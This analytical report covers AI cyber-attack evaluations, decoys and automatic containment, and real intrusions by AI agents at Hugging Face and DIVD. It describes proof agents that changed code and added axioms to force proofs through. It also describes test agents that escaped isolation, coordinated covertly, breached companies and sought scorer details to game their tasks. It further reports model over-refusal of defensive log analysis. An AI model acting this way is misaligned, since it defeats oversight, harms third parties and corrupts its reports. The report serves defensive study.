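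The work also exposed 13 bugs. Eleven were in xv6 and its programs, one was in a tool that translates the hardware model for use in proofs, and one was in the model itself, a formal description of RISC-V processors that RISC-V's standards body has adopted. In the model, one processor core could restore access to a page of memory just after another core had withdrawn it. Real processors do not necessarily behave this way, so anyone who relied on the model could have drawn wrong conclusions about them. The researchers noticed the problem because they could not complete a proof. An attacker with the same tools could also search for false assumptions this way.

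The AI agents were good at writing proofs and much worse at deciding what to prove. When one of them could not verify a function because the function contained a bug, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that assumed what it had failed to prove. A less visible problem was a theorem stating that files survive a power failure, which assumed that the computer starts with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot. The proof checker accepted the theorem because it was true under that assumption. The agents' notes mentioned the assumption in a long list of details that the researchers had not read to the end. The researchers found out only when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished.

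## AI attackers in simulated networks, with and without defenders

Few organisations run their networks on verified software. Most combine ordinary software with passwords, access rules and monitoring, and rely on people to respond to alarms. Researchers test AI models against such networks on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks made for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published the best-known results. Nobody responds to the attacks on its ranges, so the results show only how well the other layers stop an attack without that response. Tests that include defenders are smaller, and most come from companies that sell security products.

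### The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, where an attack on a simulated company takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar programs function.

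In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, an attacker that succeeded at each step 96.3 percent of the time would complete three attempts in ten, and one that succeeded 98.4 percent of the time would complete six in ten. Some steps are much harder than others, so this is only a rough guide, but a small increase in the success rate at each step can double the number of completed attacks.

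AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The first version of Mythos Preview failed every time. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure reveals little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

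Models that anyone can download were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far through The Last Ones as a leading model from November 2025. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse. At these prices, an attacker can afford many attempts.

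All of these results come from ranges without active defenders. AISI states that the ranges also lacked defensive tools, and that the models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alert. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The July report repeated that the ranges lacked defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also called for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve every range that consists only of passive, vulnerable systems.

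In Lohn's terms, such a range tests a blockade strategy but not a delay strategy. Even a low chance of detection would change the results if defenders acted on what they detected. If they had a 5 percent chance of noticing the attacker at each of the 32 steps and removed it immediately, an attacker would have a 19 percent chance of getting through all the steps unnoticed. The newer Mythos Preview would then finish about 12 percent of its attempts instead of 60 percent. Nobody knows the real chance of detection per step, and a model that had to avoid alarms might behave differently.

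### Zero Energy, a hardened range

In December 2026 AISI reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which looks for signs of attack on each machine. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the target, so the models had to find one that its builders did not know about.

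The attacker's goal was to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research network's main administrator account. On Windows, that copy can be enough to log in as the administrator.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

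The range was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation.

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore warned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

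The layers still slowed the attackers. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. If a security team takes 24 hours on average to notice such an attack, then by Lohn's delay equation GPT-6 Astra would have a 17 percent chance of finishing its median run unnoticed, and GPT-6.2 Astra a 53 percent chance. If the team takes one hour on average, both chances are negligible. Even the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would go unnoticed only 0.5 percent of the time.

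These figures depend on the team acting as soon as it notices the attack, and on the models being no better at hiding than the attackers the team is used to. Some evidence suggests that hiding is one of the models' weaker skills. In separate challenges reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent and 51 percent. A model's success on ranges where alarms have no consequences gives little idea of how it would do against people who are watching for it.

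Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", although the same model solved Zero Energy every time. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the router error helped the model on AISI's range.

### Contests between attacking and defending agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) used AI agents for both attack and defence in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a security training platform. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team used one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. The defending agent had full administrator access, while the attacking agent was given only the other machine's address. Each contest lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services stopped working. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet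 4, a model from 2025.

Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3 percent) patched at least one flaw and 13 (28.3 percent) broke into the other team's machine. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But a patch achieves little if it breaks the service, and only 11 teams (23.9 percent) patched a flaw while keeping their services fully available. Only seven (15.2 percent) also kept the attackers out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

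Balassone and colleagues' sample is too small to establish their conclusion that attack and defence were nearly equal. By the strictest criterion, the results are compatible with anything from a defender advantage of about 4 percentage points to an attacker advantage of about 30.

In the match-by-match results, attackers broke into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something and five of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing. Patching therefore made no visible difference to whether attackers got in. The defenders may have fixed a different flaw from the one the attackers used, or fixed the right one too late. Some machines may also have had obvious flaws, which both sides found more easily.

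The time limit probably held the attackers back, since only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People also had to redirect agents that had strayed from their task, so the contests did not test fully autonomous attack or defence.

At least two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. In a later paper, *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) writes that the contests showed defending agents "out-patch attackers", which is true only by the loosest criterion. He also reports newer tests on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, in which his company's defending agent contained attacks that fully compromised the same robots when it was not running. Two robots are much simpler to defend than a company network, where an attacker has many more places to go.

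Independent evidence on AI defenders is scarce, and other vendors are less optimistic. The security company Simbian benchmarked leading models on records of real activity instead of set questions. SecurityBrief US reports that the models fell well short of acting as stand-alone defenders.

### Decoys

A *decoy* is a fake file, login or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a document called "passwords" that contains no real ones. When someone uses it, the defender gets an alarm. A decoy does not lengthen the attacker's route to the target, so in the delay equation it raises the rate of detection but leaves the time per layer unchanged. As with any check on each action, working faster does not help the attacker get past it.

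AI models seem easier to fool than people. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports research by the security company Horizon3 in which AI models fell for decoys 78.5 percent of the time and human hackers 37 percent. Some of the most advanced models fell for them more than 90 percent of the time. According to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's own summary by Prinos, Brush and Denton, the research covered 21 models and 10,962 decisions, and compared the models with 47 human *red-teamers*, who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

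The table applies such rates to an attacker who encounters several decoys, assuming each is an independent chance of detection. The last column adds a hypothetical model that falls for a decoy only 10 percent of the time.

| Decoys encountered | Human (37%) | AI model (78.5%) | Wary AI model (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% unnoticed | 21.5% unnoticed | 90% unnoticed |
| 3 | 25% unnoticed | 1% unnoticed | 73% unnoticed |
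| 5 | 10% unnoticed | 0.05% unnoticed | 59% unnoticed |

It is also optimistic to assume that decoys fail independently. A model that recognises one fake login will probably recognise others made in the same way, so five similar decoys may give little more protection than one.

Horizon3, which did the research, sells automated security testing and so has an interest in the result. Its chief executive, Snehal Antani, calls decoys the "cheapest, fastest, most effective" way to catch AI hackers. He says the models fall for decoys because their training on public security data taught them that such files are worth opening. Horizon3 also found that the models were better than the humans at spotting real vulnerabilities. The models may therefore fall for decoys partly because they are thorough, since an attacker that tries everything finds more flaws and touches more decoys.

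Another vendor, Ensign InfoSecurity, published results in August 2026 that The Straits Times also describes. All ten of the leading models it tested broke into its test system, a step Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Fake logins are well suited to this stage, because an attacker short of working passwords is likely to try any it finds. But this weakness may already be disappearing, given how reliably the two Astra models got through Zero Energy a few months later.

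The effect of decoys may fade as well. Horizon3 found that even advanced models sometimes identified a decoy and attacked it anyway. If a model can already tell that a file is probably fake, its operator may only need to tell it to leave such files alone. Developers could also train models on networks full of decoys and penalise every alarm they trigger. Ranges like AISI's have given models no reason to be careful, so the 78.5 percent figure may apply to attackers that nobody has yet tried to make cautious.

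Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, argues that attackers will find it hard to learn to avoid them. An attacking agent has to explore an unfamiliar network and follow promising leads, and a model that ignores everything tempting will also miss the real passwords. Suppose one in five password files on a network is fake and looks exactly like the others. An attacker who has to open four of them has a 41 percent chance of avoiding every fake, however intelligent it is. Tracebit's argument is therefore strongest for decoys that attackers cannot distinguish from what they imitate. Such decoys are difficult to make because people leave traces when they use real passwords, while a fake one may sit untouched for years.

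Some decoys hinder the attacker as well as raising an alarm. Tracebit has tried ones that lead an agent into false trails and unsolvable problems, which wastes the attacker's time and money, while the defender pays only once to set the trap. These decoys add friction, so a more skilled agent should see through them sooner. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks* that the company also hid short pieces of text in fake secrets to trigger the attacking model's own safety rules and make it stop. Successful attacks fell sharply across five leading models. As with the safety filters on GPT-5.5, attackers can avoid this by using a model without such rules.

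### Automatic containment

A decoy only raises an alert. If the alert waits in a queue, it does no more good than the alarms at Y-12 did. *Automatic containment* means letting software respond without asking a person first, for example by disconnecting a machine, suspending an account or cancelling a login session.

This can remove nearly all of the response time. According to figures from the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Business Standard, the average breakout time fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. If an alarm goes off one minute after an intruder enters and a person takes half an hour to approve disconnecting the machine, the average intruder will have moved to another machine two minutes before the approval. If software disconnects the machine within ten seconds of the alarm, the intruder is still on it. To stop a 27-second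 breakout, the alarm has to be faster too, and any procedure that includes a phone call will take too long.

The benefit is largest when the alarm comes early and only the first machine is affected. Cleaning up afterwards is also especially important against AI attackers. RAND saw one AI model use what a different model had already achieved on the same system, which saved time and money. If an organisation stops an intruder but leaves the intruder's stolen accounts or hidden entrances in place, the next attacker may therefore have much less left to do.

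#### False alarms

The obvious drawback is that software will sometimes cut off innocent people. Suppose a program watches 2,000 laptops and each day wrongly flags one in a thousand of them, disconnecting two innocent employees a day, or 730 a year. If the company has five real intrusions a year, more than 99 percent of the disconnections are mistakes. If each mistake takes away half an hour of work, employees lose 365 hours a year, which a large company might accept in order to stop five intrusions. It would not accept the same error rate on the machines that run its factory or process its payments.

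An AI attacker that makes a mistake can usually try again, as Security Magazine observes, but a confident mistake by a defender can do serious harm. The contests on Hack The Box gave some idea of how common such harm might be. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost availability points, as did seven of the 21 teams that patched nothing. Patching was therefore not the only cause, but Balassone and colleagues saw defending agents frequently change settings that had nothing wrong with them. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that its agents can contain an intrusion in minutes, but also reports that one of them made a configuration error while changing the passwords for a simulated company.

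Companies have responded by letting software act alone only on routine matters. An executive quoted by Business Standard calls this "bounded autonomy", in which AI investigates alerts and people make the critical decisions. But critical decisions are often urgent. If an attacker is about to take over the server that controls every account, and the software needs human approval to act on that server, the attacker can continue until a person responds.

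A better dividing line is how easily someone can undo the action. Software can safely suspend one login session on weak evidence, because the user only has to log in again. An alarm from a decoy is stronger evidence than an unusual login time, because ordinary employees rarely touch decoys. The consultancy Booz Allen recommends using them to trigger containment before an intruder reaches important systems. When an alarm is doubtful, software could, for example, hold all changes to administrator accounts for an hour while someone checks, so that a false alarm causes a delay instead of a shutdown.

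#### Lock-outs that the attacker wants

Attackers can also deliberately trigger an automatic response to cause disruption. If accounts lock after ten wrong passwords to prevent guessing, an attacker with a list of 1,000 employees can lock them all out with 10,000 wrong guesses. A machine can do this quickly, without a valid password or a software flaw, and the lockout could stop the company's work for a morning.

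Forged evidence could do the same to machines. The models on Zero Energy faked connections that seemed to come from inside the network. If containment software disconnects any address that appears in an alarm, an attacker with that ability could make it disconnect the company's own servers. The attacker could also use the confusion as cover, or cause so many false disconnections that the staff turn the system off, much as the guards at Y-12 came to ignore their alarms.

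Defenders can make this harder by acting against the source of suspicious traffic instead of the account it targets, and by requiring two different kinds of evidence before disconnecting anything important. They can also limit how much the software may disconnect by itself, but an attacker can deliberately use up that limit. If the software may isolate 20 machines an hour without asking a person, an attacker can set off 20 false alarms and then start the real intrusion on a twenty-first machine, which the software can't isolate until a person approves.

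## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Nobody responded to the attacks on AISI's simulated networks, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, that had automated monitoring and staff to act on what it detected. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and its servers automatically process the files that users upload. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit tasks of which Mythos Preview had solved 157. OpenAI had turned off its safety filters to measure what the models could do, but nobody had asked the agents to attack a company.

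Most of what outsiders know comes from three accounts. Hugging Face issued a statement on July 16 and a long timeline on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was far more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI models. They took no payment except free use of those models. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded its safeguards and its response to the attack.

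### From first entry to attribution

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report, except for the last recorded action, which comes from Hugging Face.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents in OpenAI's tests reach the internet |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user keys in a public dataset |
| July 11, 04:38 | First entry: a Hugging Face server gives an agent internal data |
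| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, before about 05:00 | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of machines |
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action; Hugging Face cuts the agents off that day |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
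| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the first signal of the attack to AI-assisted detection, in which a language model sorts through security alerts, but does not give the time of that signal. Outsiders therefore cannot divide the 58 hours between the first entry and the last recorded action into detection time and response time. July 11 was a Saturday, and after the attack Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that an alert had waited for somebody to read it, though the company does not confirm that.

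The attack had also weakened before Hugging Face ended it. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped around the start of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. They do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the agents had found little they could use. The company may have succeeded on Monday partly because the attack was much smaller by then.

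Tracing the attack to its source took another week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen keys that OpenAI staff had found while investigating their own alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned from the reply that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Until then, cutting the agents off from one victim had not stopped them at their source. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym on July 19, when agents took over parts of OpenAI's own network.

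Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes a search for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible, and they had a way to produce the passwords that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, so their version is more convincing than one inferred from server logs. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to such tests, which is consistent with either version.

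### Seven layers

None of the reports counts the layers. A rough count gives seven between the agents and Hugging Face's source code.

| Layer | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Network limits around OpenAI's tests | Unknown flaw in a service the agents were allowed to use |
| Hugging Face user keys | Users had left working keys in public |
| Safe processing of uploaded files | Software flaws |
| Separation of a program from the machine it runs on | Overly broad permissions |
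| Access control on groups of machines | Key stored within the agents' reach |
| The company's private network | Key stored within the agents' reach |
| Access to private source code | Key stored within the agents' reach |

All seven were meant as hard barriers, and each failed because an assumption behind it was false. A long random key, for example, is impossible to guess, but the agents found keys that somebody had published. The search still added friction, because an attacker needed patience to find the published keys, and more patience to find a sequence of small mistakes that led from an uploaded file to the source code.

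The failures of the last three layers were correlated, because anyone who could read the stored keys could pass all three. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that once the agents could run commands, they relied mostly on exposed credentials. If seven independent layers each failed 43 percent of the time, as in Lohn's example, about one attempt in 370 would get through. If the last three always failed together, they would count as one layer, and about one attempt in 68 would get through.

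Some restrictions worked. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models involved, got onto a server and tried to read the wider system's secrets, but could not because the server's account lacked permission. Other agents got further by a different route. The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went into use, and the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

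OpenAI writes that the agents attacked "hardened production environments", whereas Hugging Face, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, describes "ordinary weaknesses". Hugging Face's description is more credible because the company is admitting its own mistakes and because published keys and broad permissions are common faults. The incident therefore gives little evidence about how such agents would do against a carefully maintained network.

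OpenAI also had warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after a service went down, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that the company missed or did not act on. As at Y-12, the people judging the alarms underestimated them even though the sensors had worked.

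### What persistence did

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and sorted them into some 6,280 groups. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, wrote in SC Media that most of them went nowhere. In his view, the agents differed from a human attacker in how long they could keep following weak leads.

The agents acted more slowly than the total suggests. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. Ten people working around the clock, each taking one action every two minutes, would almost match that rate. But the count covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover from one outside machine that the agents used as a base, so the true number is higher.

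Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents had an unusual reason to keep going, because some of their tasks may be impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also trained the internal model that did most of the damage to be persistent. Unlike a burglar, who can try another house, an agent with one impossible task and a large budget has no easier target to switch to, so it keeps looking for another way in.

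A layer must withstand more attempts from a persistent attacker. If a layer stops 99.9 percent of attempts, an attacker who gives up after 100 independent tries has about a 10 percent chance of getting through, while one who makes 6,280 will almost certainly succeed. Keeping the risk at 5 percent would require a layer that fails only once in about 2,000 attempts against the first attacker, and once in about 122,000 against the second. The second figure overstates the reliability Hugging Face would have needed, because the real attempts overlapped and many of the 6,280 groups were probably routine steps. Only a hard barrier without a hole withstands any number of attempts, and several of Hugging Face's hard barriers had holes.

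Sharing made the agents' persistence more effective. Lohn's model of learning attackers assumes that they keep their discoveries to themselves, but here an agent that found the 14 user keys posted them for the others. When one agent got data out of a Hugging Face server and another confirmed the method, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. This is closer to Lohn's 2019 rule, in which a layer broken by one attacker counts as broken for all of them. If each of 700 agents would need 100 hours to break a layer, a defender who finds and repairs every break within an hour needs more than seven layers, and one who takes two days needs more than 336. The agents duplicated a lot of each other's work and sometimes got in each other's way, so 700 overstates their combined effort.

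The agents could also sacrifice individual members more easily than most human gangs could. Some ran experiments to help the group even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. Others tried to recruit agents that had little of their budget left.

Repairs did not last long. After OpenAI rebuilt its service on July 6, three early attempts to get out through it failed, but agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on July 8, about a day after testing resumed. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a key and tools that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights without having to find the original flaw again.

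### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack as well as to detect it. It had to work out which keys the attacking agents had touched, because any key it failed to revoke would have let them back in. The company gave the log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the affected keys and separated real damage from decoy activity. It reports that this took hours instead of the usual days.

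Hugging Face first tried commercial models that run on their providers' computers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish an attacker from a victim. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, which also meant that the stolen keys were not sent to an outside provider. The company recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need one.

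This was probably not an isolated problem. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites an unreviewed study in which models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, and refused 43.8 percent of requests to make a system more secure. The study used a single benchmark, so the rates may differ elsewhere. If a delay strategy relies on a commercial model for its response, that step is untested, and the defender may discover only during an attack that the model will refuse.

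The saving from days to hours is Hugging Face's own estimate, and nobody ran the same analysis by hand for comparison. The company also does not make clear how much of the work it did while the agents were still inside its systems. Faster analysis shortens the response only if it happens while the agents are still inside. After that, it mainly makes the clean-up faster and more complete.

### Did speed decide the outcome?

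Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Willison reports that the company also thought a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that speed was the main difference. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review from July 2026, warns that there is no comparable human-paced case to measure that difference against.

The recorded times only weakly support the claim. The agents first ran a command on a server 11 and a half hours after the first server leaked data, and within two more hours they were running commands on several. CrowdStrike's average breakout time for 2025, meaning the time intruders took to move from the first compromised machine to another, was 29 minutes. The measures differ, since the agents seem to have entered several servers by the same route instead of moving from one to the next, but none of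 the agents' times looks faster than an experienced criminal's. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), citing the company's timeline, gives 4 hours and 53 minutes from the first foothold to full control of individual machines. This does not conflict with OpenAI's figure of just under 13 hours, which measures the time to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

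A defender who noticed the first leak, responded within 11 hours and revoked the leaked keys would have stopped the agents before they ran any commands. People can respond that quickly, even at a weekend, if somebody is on call. Hugging Face lost mainly because it took more than two days to respond, a delay that would also have helped a patient human intruder.

Response speed mattered more at OpenAI on July 19. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to the company's monitoring tool, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. They had started reading the secrets by 14:43, so a response within two and a half hours would have prevented most of this.

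OpenAI has since set itself tighter limits. Its new monitoring, which checks the models' reasoning as well as their actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June they let the tests continue when they were unsure. On July 19, the new rule would have stopped the tests by about 13:03. OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was responsible for the incident and is judging with hindsight, but the warnings it received in June and July make the claim plausible.

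The agents were also restrained. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would not have needed the last day and a half of the attack, so the 58 hours that Hugging Face survived don't show how long a defender can safely take to respond.

Speed probably mattered most in the search for a way in. At five minutes for each of the 17,600 recorded actions, the work would take one person almost 1,500 hours, or about nine months full-time, and a team of ten nearly four weeks. An expert would have skipped many of the dead ends, so the time saved could be much smaller. But Hugging Face would have had many more chances to notice a team that spent weeks probing it, and the team might have given up before finding the route that worked.

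## Response times in the DIVD intrusion and the PHP flaws of autumn 2026

Hugging Face needed 58 hours to stop its intruders, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that time passed before it noticed them. A smaller break-in two months later is better documented. On September 21, 2026, AI agents got into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit whose mostly volunteer researchers look for flaws in other people's software and warn the owners. DIVD noticed within 19 minutes but took about 28 hours to contain the attack. A month later, attackers and the people who install patches were in a similar race over newly disclosed flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites.

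### The break-in at DIVD

The attackers came in through Zammad, the program DIVD used to handle support requests. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), they combined two zero-days. One let them run commands on the server without logging in, and the other turned Zammad's limited account on that server into one with full control. DIVD said both steps together took seconds because AI agents carried them out. The agents then reached other services and copied data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* reports that the data included volunteers' email addresses.

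DIVD later identified the attackers' tool as ARTEX, according to Lahousse's Dutch news review *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (2026). ARTEX connects a language model of the user's choice to ordinary hacking tools and lets several agents plan and carry out an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that someone using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as free software for testing one's own defences.

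The agents were fast and careless. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy". At one point the agents spoiled their own attempt to intercept traffic by guessing passwords at the same time. They also filled their scripts with comments explaining each step, which made it much easier for DIVD to reconstruct what they had done. The noise may partly explain why DIVD noticed so quickly, in which case a quieter attacker would have had longer than 19 minutes.

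DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, published its own account, *Full disclosure, especially when it is us*, on November 25. Detection took 19 minutes. The response began about 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. DIVD announced the break-in on September 24, although Infosecurity Magazine gives that as the date of the first suspicious activity.

### Where the 28 hours went

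To stop an intruder, defenders have to notice the intrusion, investigate the alarm, decide what to do, and contain the attacker by cutting off the machines, accounts and connections it is using. At DIVD, noticing took 19 minutes and containing took nine hours. The 19 hours in between must have included the first investigation, the decision to act, and any time when nobody was looking at the alarm.

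Cyber Security News argues that the biggest delay often comes after the alert, which sits in a queue before someone recognises that it describes a real incident. A volunteer organisation is especially exposed to this delay because most of its people have other jobs.

Lohn's 2019 rule compares the time a defender takes to discover and repair a broken layer with the time an attacker takes to break one. It gives a rough idea of how much the delay mattered. Suppose each layer holds a fast attacker for five minutes, and the first one raises the alarm. DIVD would have needed 340 layers to last 28 hours and 19 minutes. The table shows how that number changes if DIVD speeds up different parts of its response.

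| Response | Entry to containment | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 28 h 19 min | 340 |
| Detection takes 1 minute | 28 h 1 min | 337 |
| Response starts immediately after detection | 9 h 19 min | 112 |
| Response starts after 10 minutes and takes an hour | 1 h 29 min | 18 |
| Software isolates the server 10 seconds after detection | 19 min 10 s | 4 |

Better detection would have reduced the 340 layers DIVD needed by only three. Most of the improvement comes from acting sooner, and only the last row describes a network that anyone could realistically build. Five minutes per layer may be too high an estimate, since DIVD's attackers got through two layers in seconds. If every layer held for only ten seconds, DIVD would have needed more than 10,000 layers to cover its actual response time, and 115 even with automatic isolation.

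Slower attackers would have succeeded too. Even if each layer delayed a human attacker for two hours, it would take 15 layers to delay them for more than 28 hours. The DIVD case is therefore weak evidence that machine speed made the difference, for the same reason as the Hugging Face case.

AI can shorten some of these steps more than others. Sweet Security, which sells security software, writes that AI can cut the time spent piecing together evidence from hours to minutes, but that this "does nothing to the time it takes to act". Hugging Face's experience with its log of 17,000 events supports the first claim. The second depends on who has to approve the action, since software can also disconnect a machine.

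Many organisations depend on outside specialists to investigate attacks and clean up after them. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that these specialists may not be available immediately during a surge of attacks. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports a similar warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers think security teams will have to reorganise to cope with the work. If a firm has ten teams, each incident occupies a team for nine hours, and attackers hit a hundred of its clients at once, the last ten clients wait 81 hours before anyone starts. An attacker who runs many agents in parallel can therefore lengthen each victim's response time without getting any faster, and the victims' drills would not reveal this delay in advance.

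#### Cutting off an agent that adapts

Containment is harder when the attacker reacts to it. In one recorded intrusion, an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it. If responders need ten minutes to find and close each new route, such an agent is idle less than 5 percent of the time. Responders do better to map all the accounts and machines the agent controls and cut them off together, but the agent keeps working while they do the mapping. This may be one reason containment at DIVD took nine hours.

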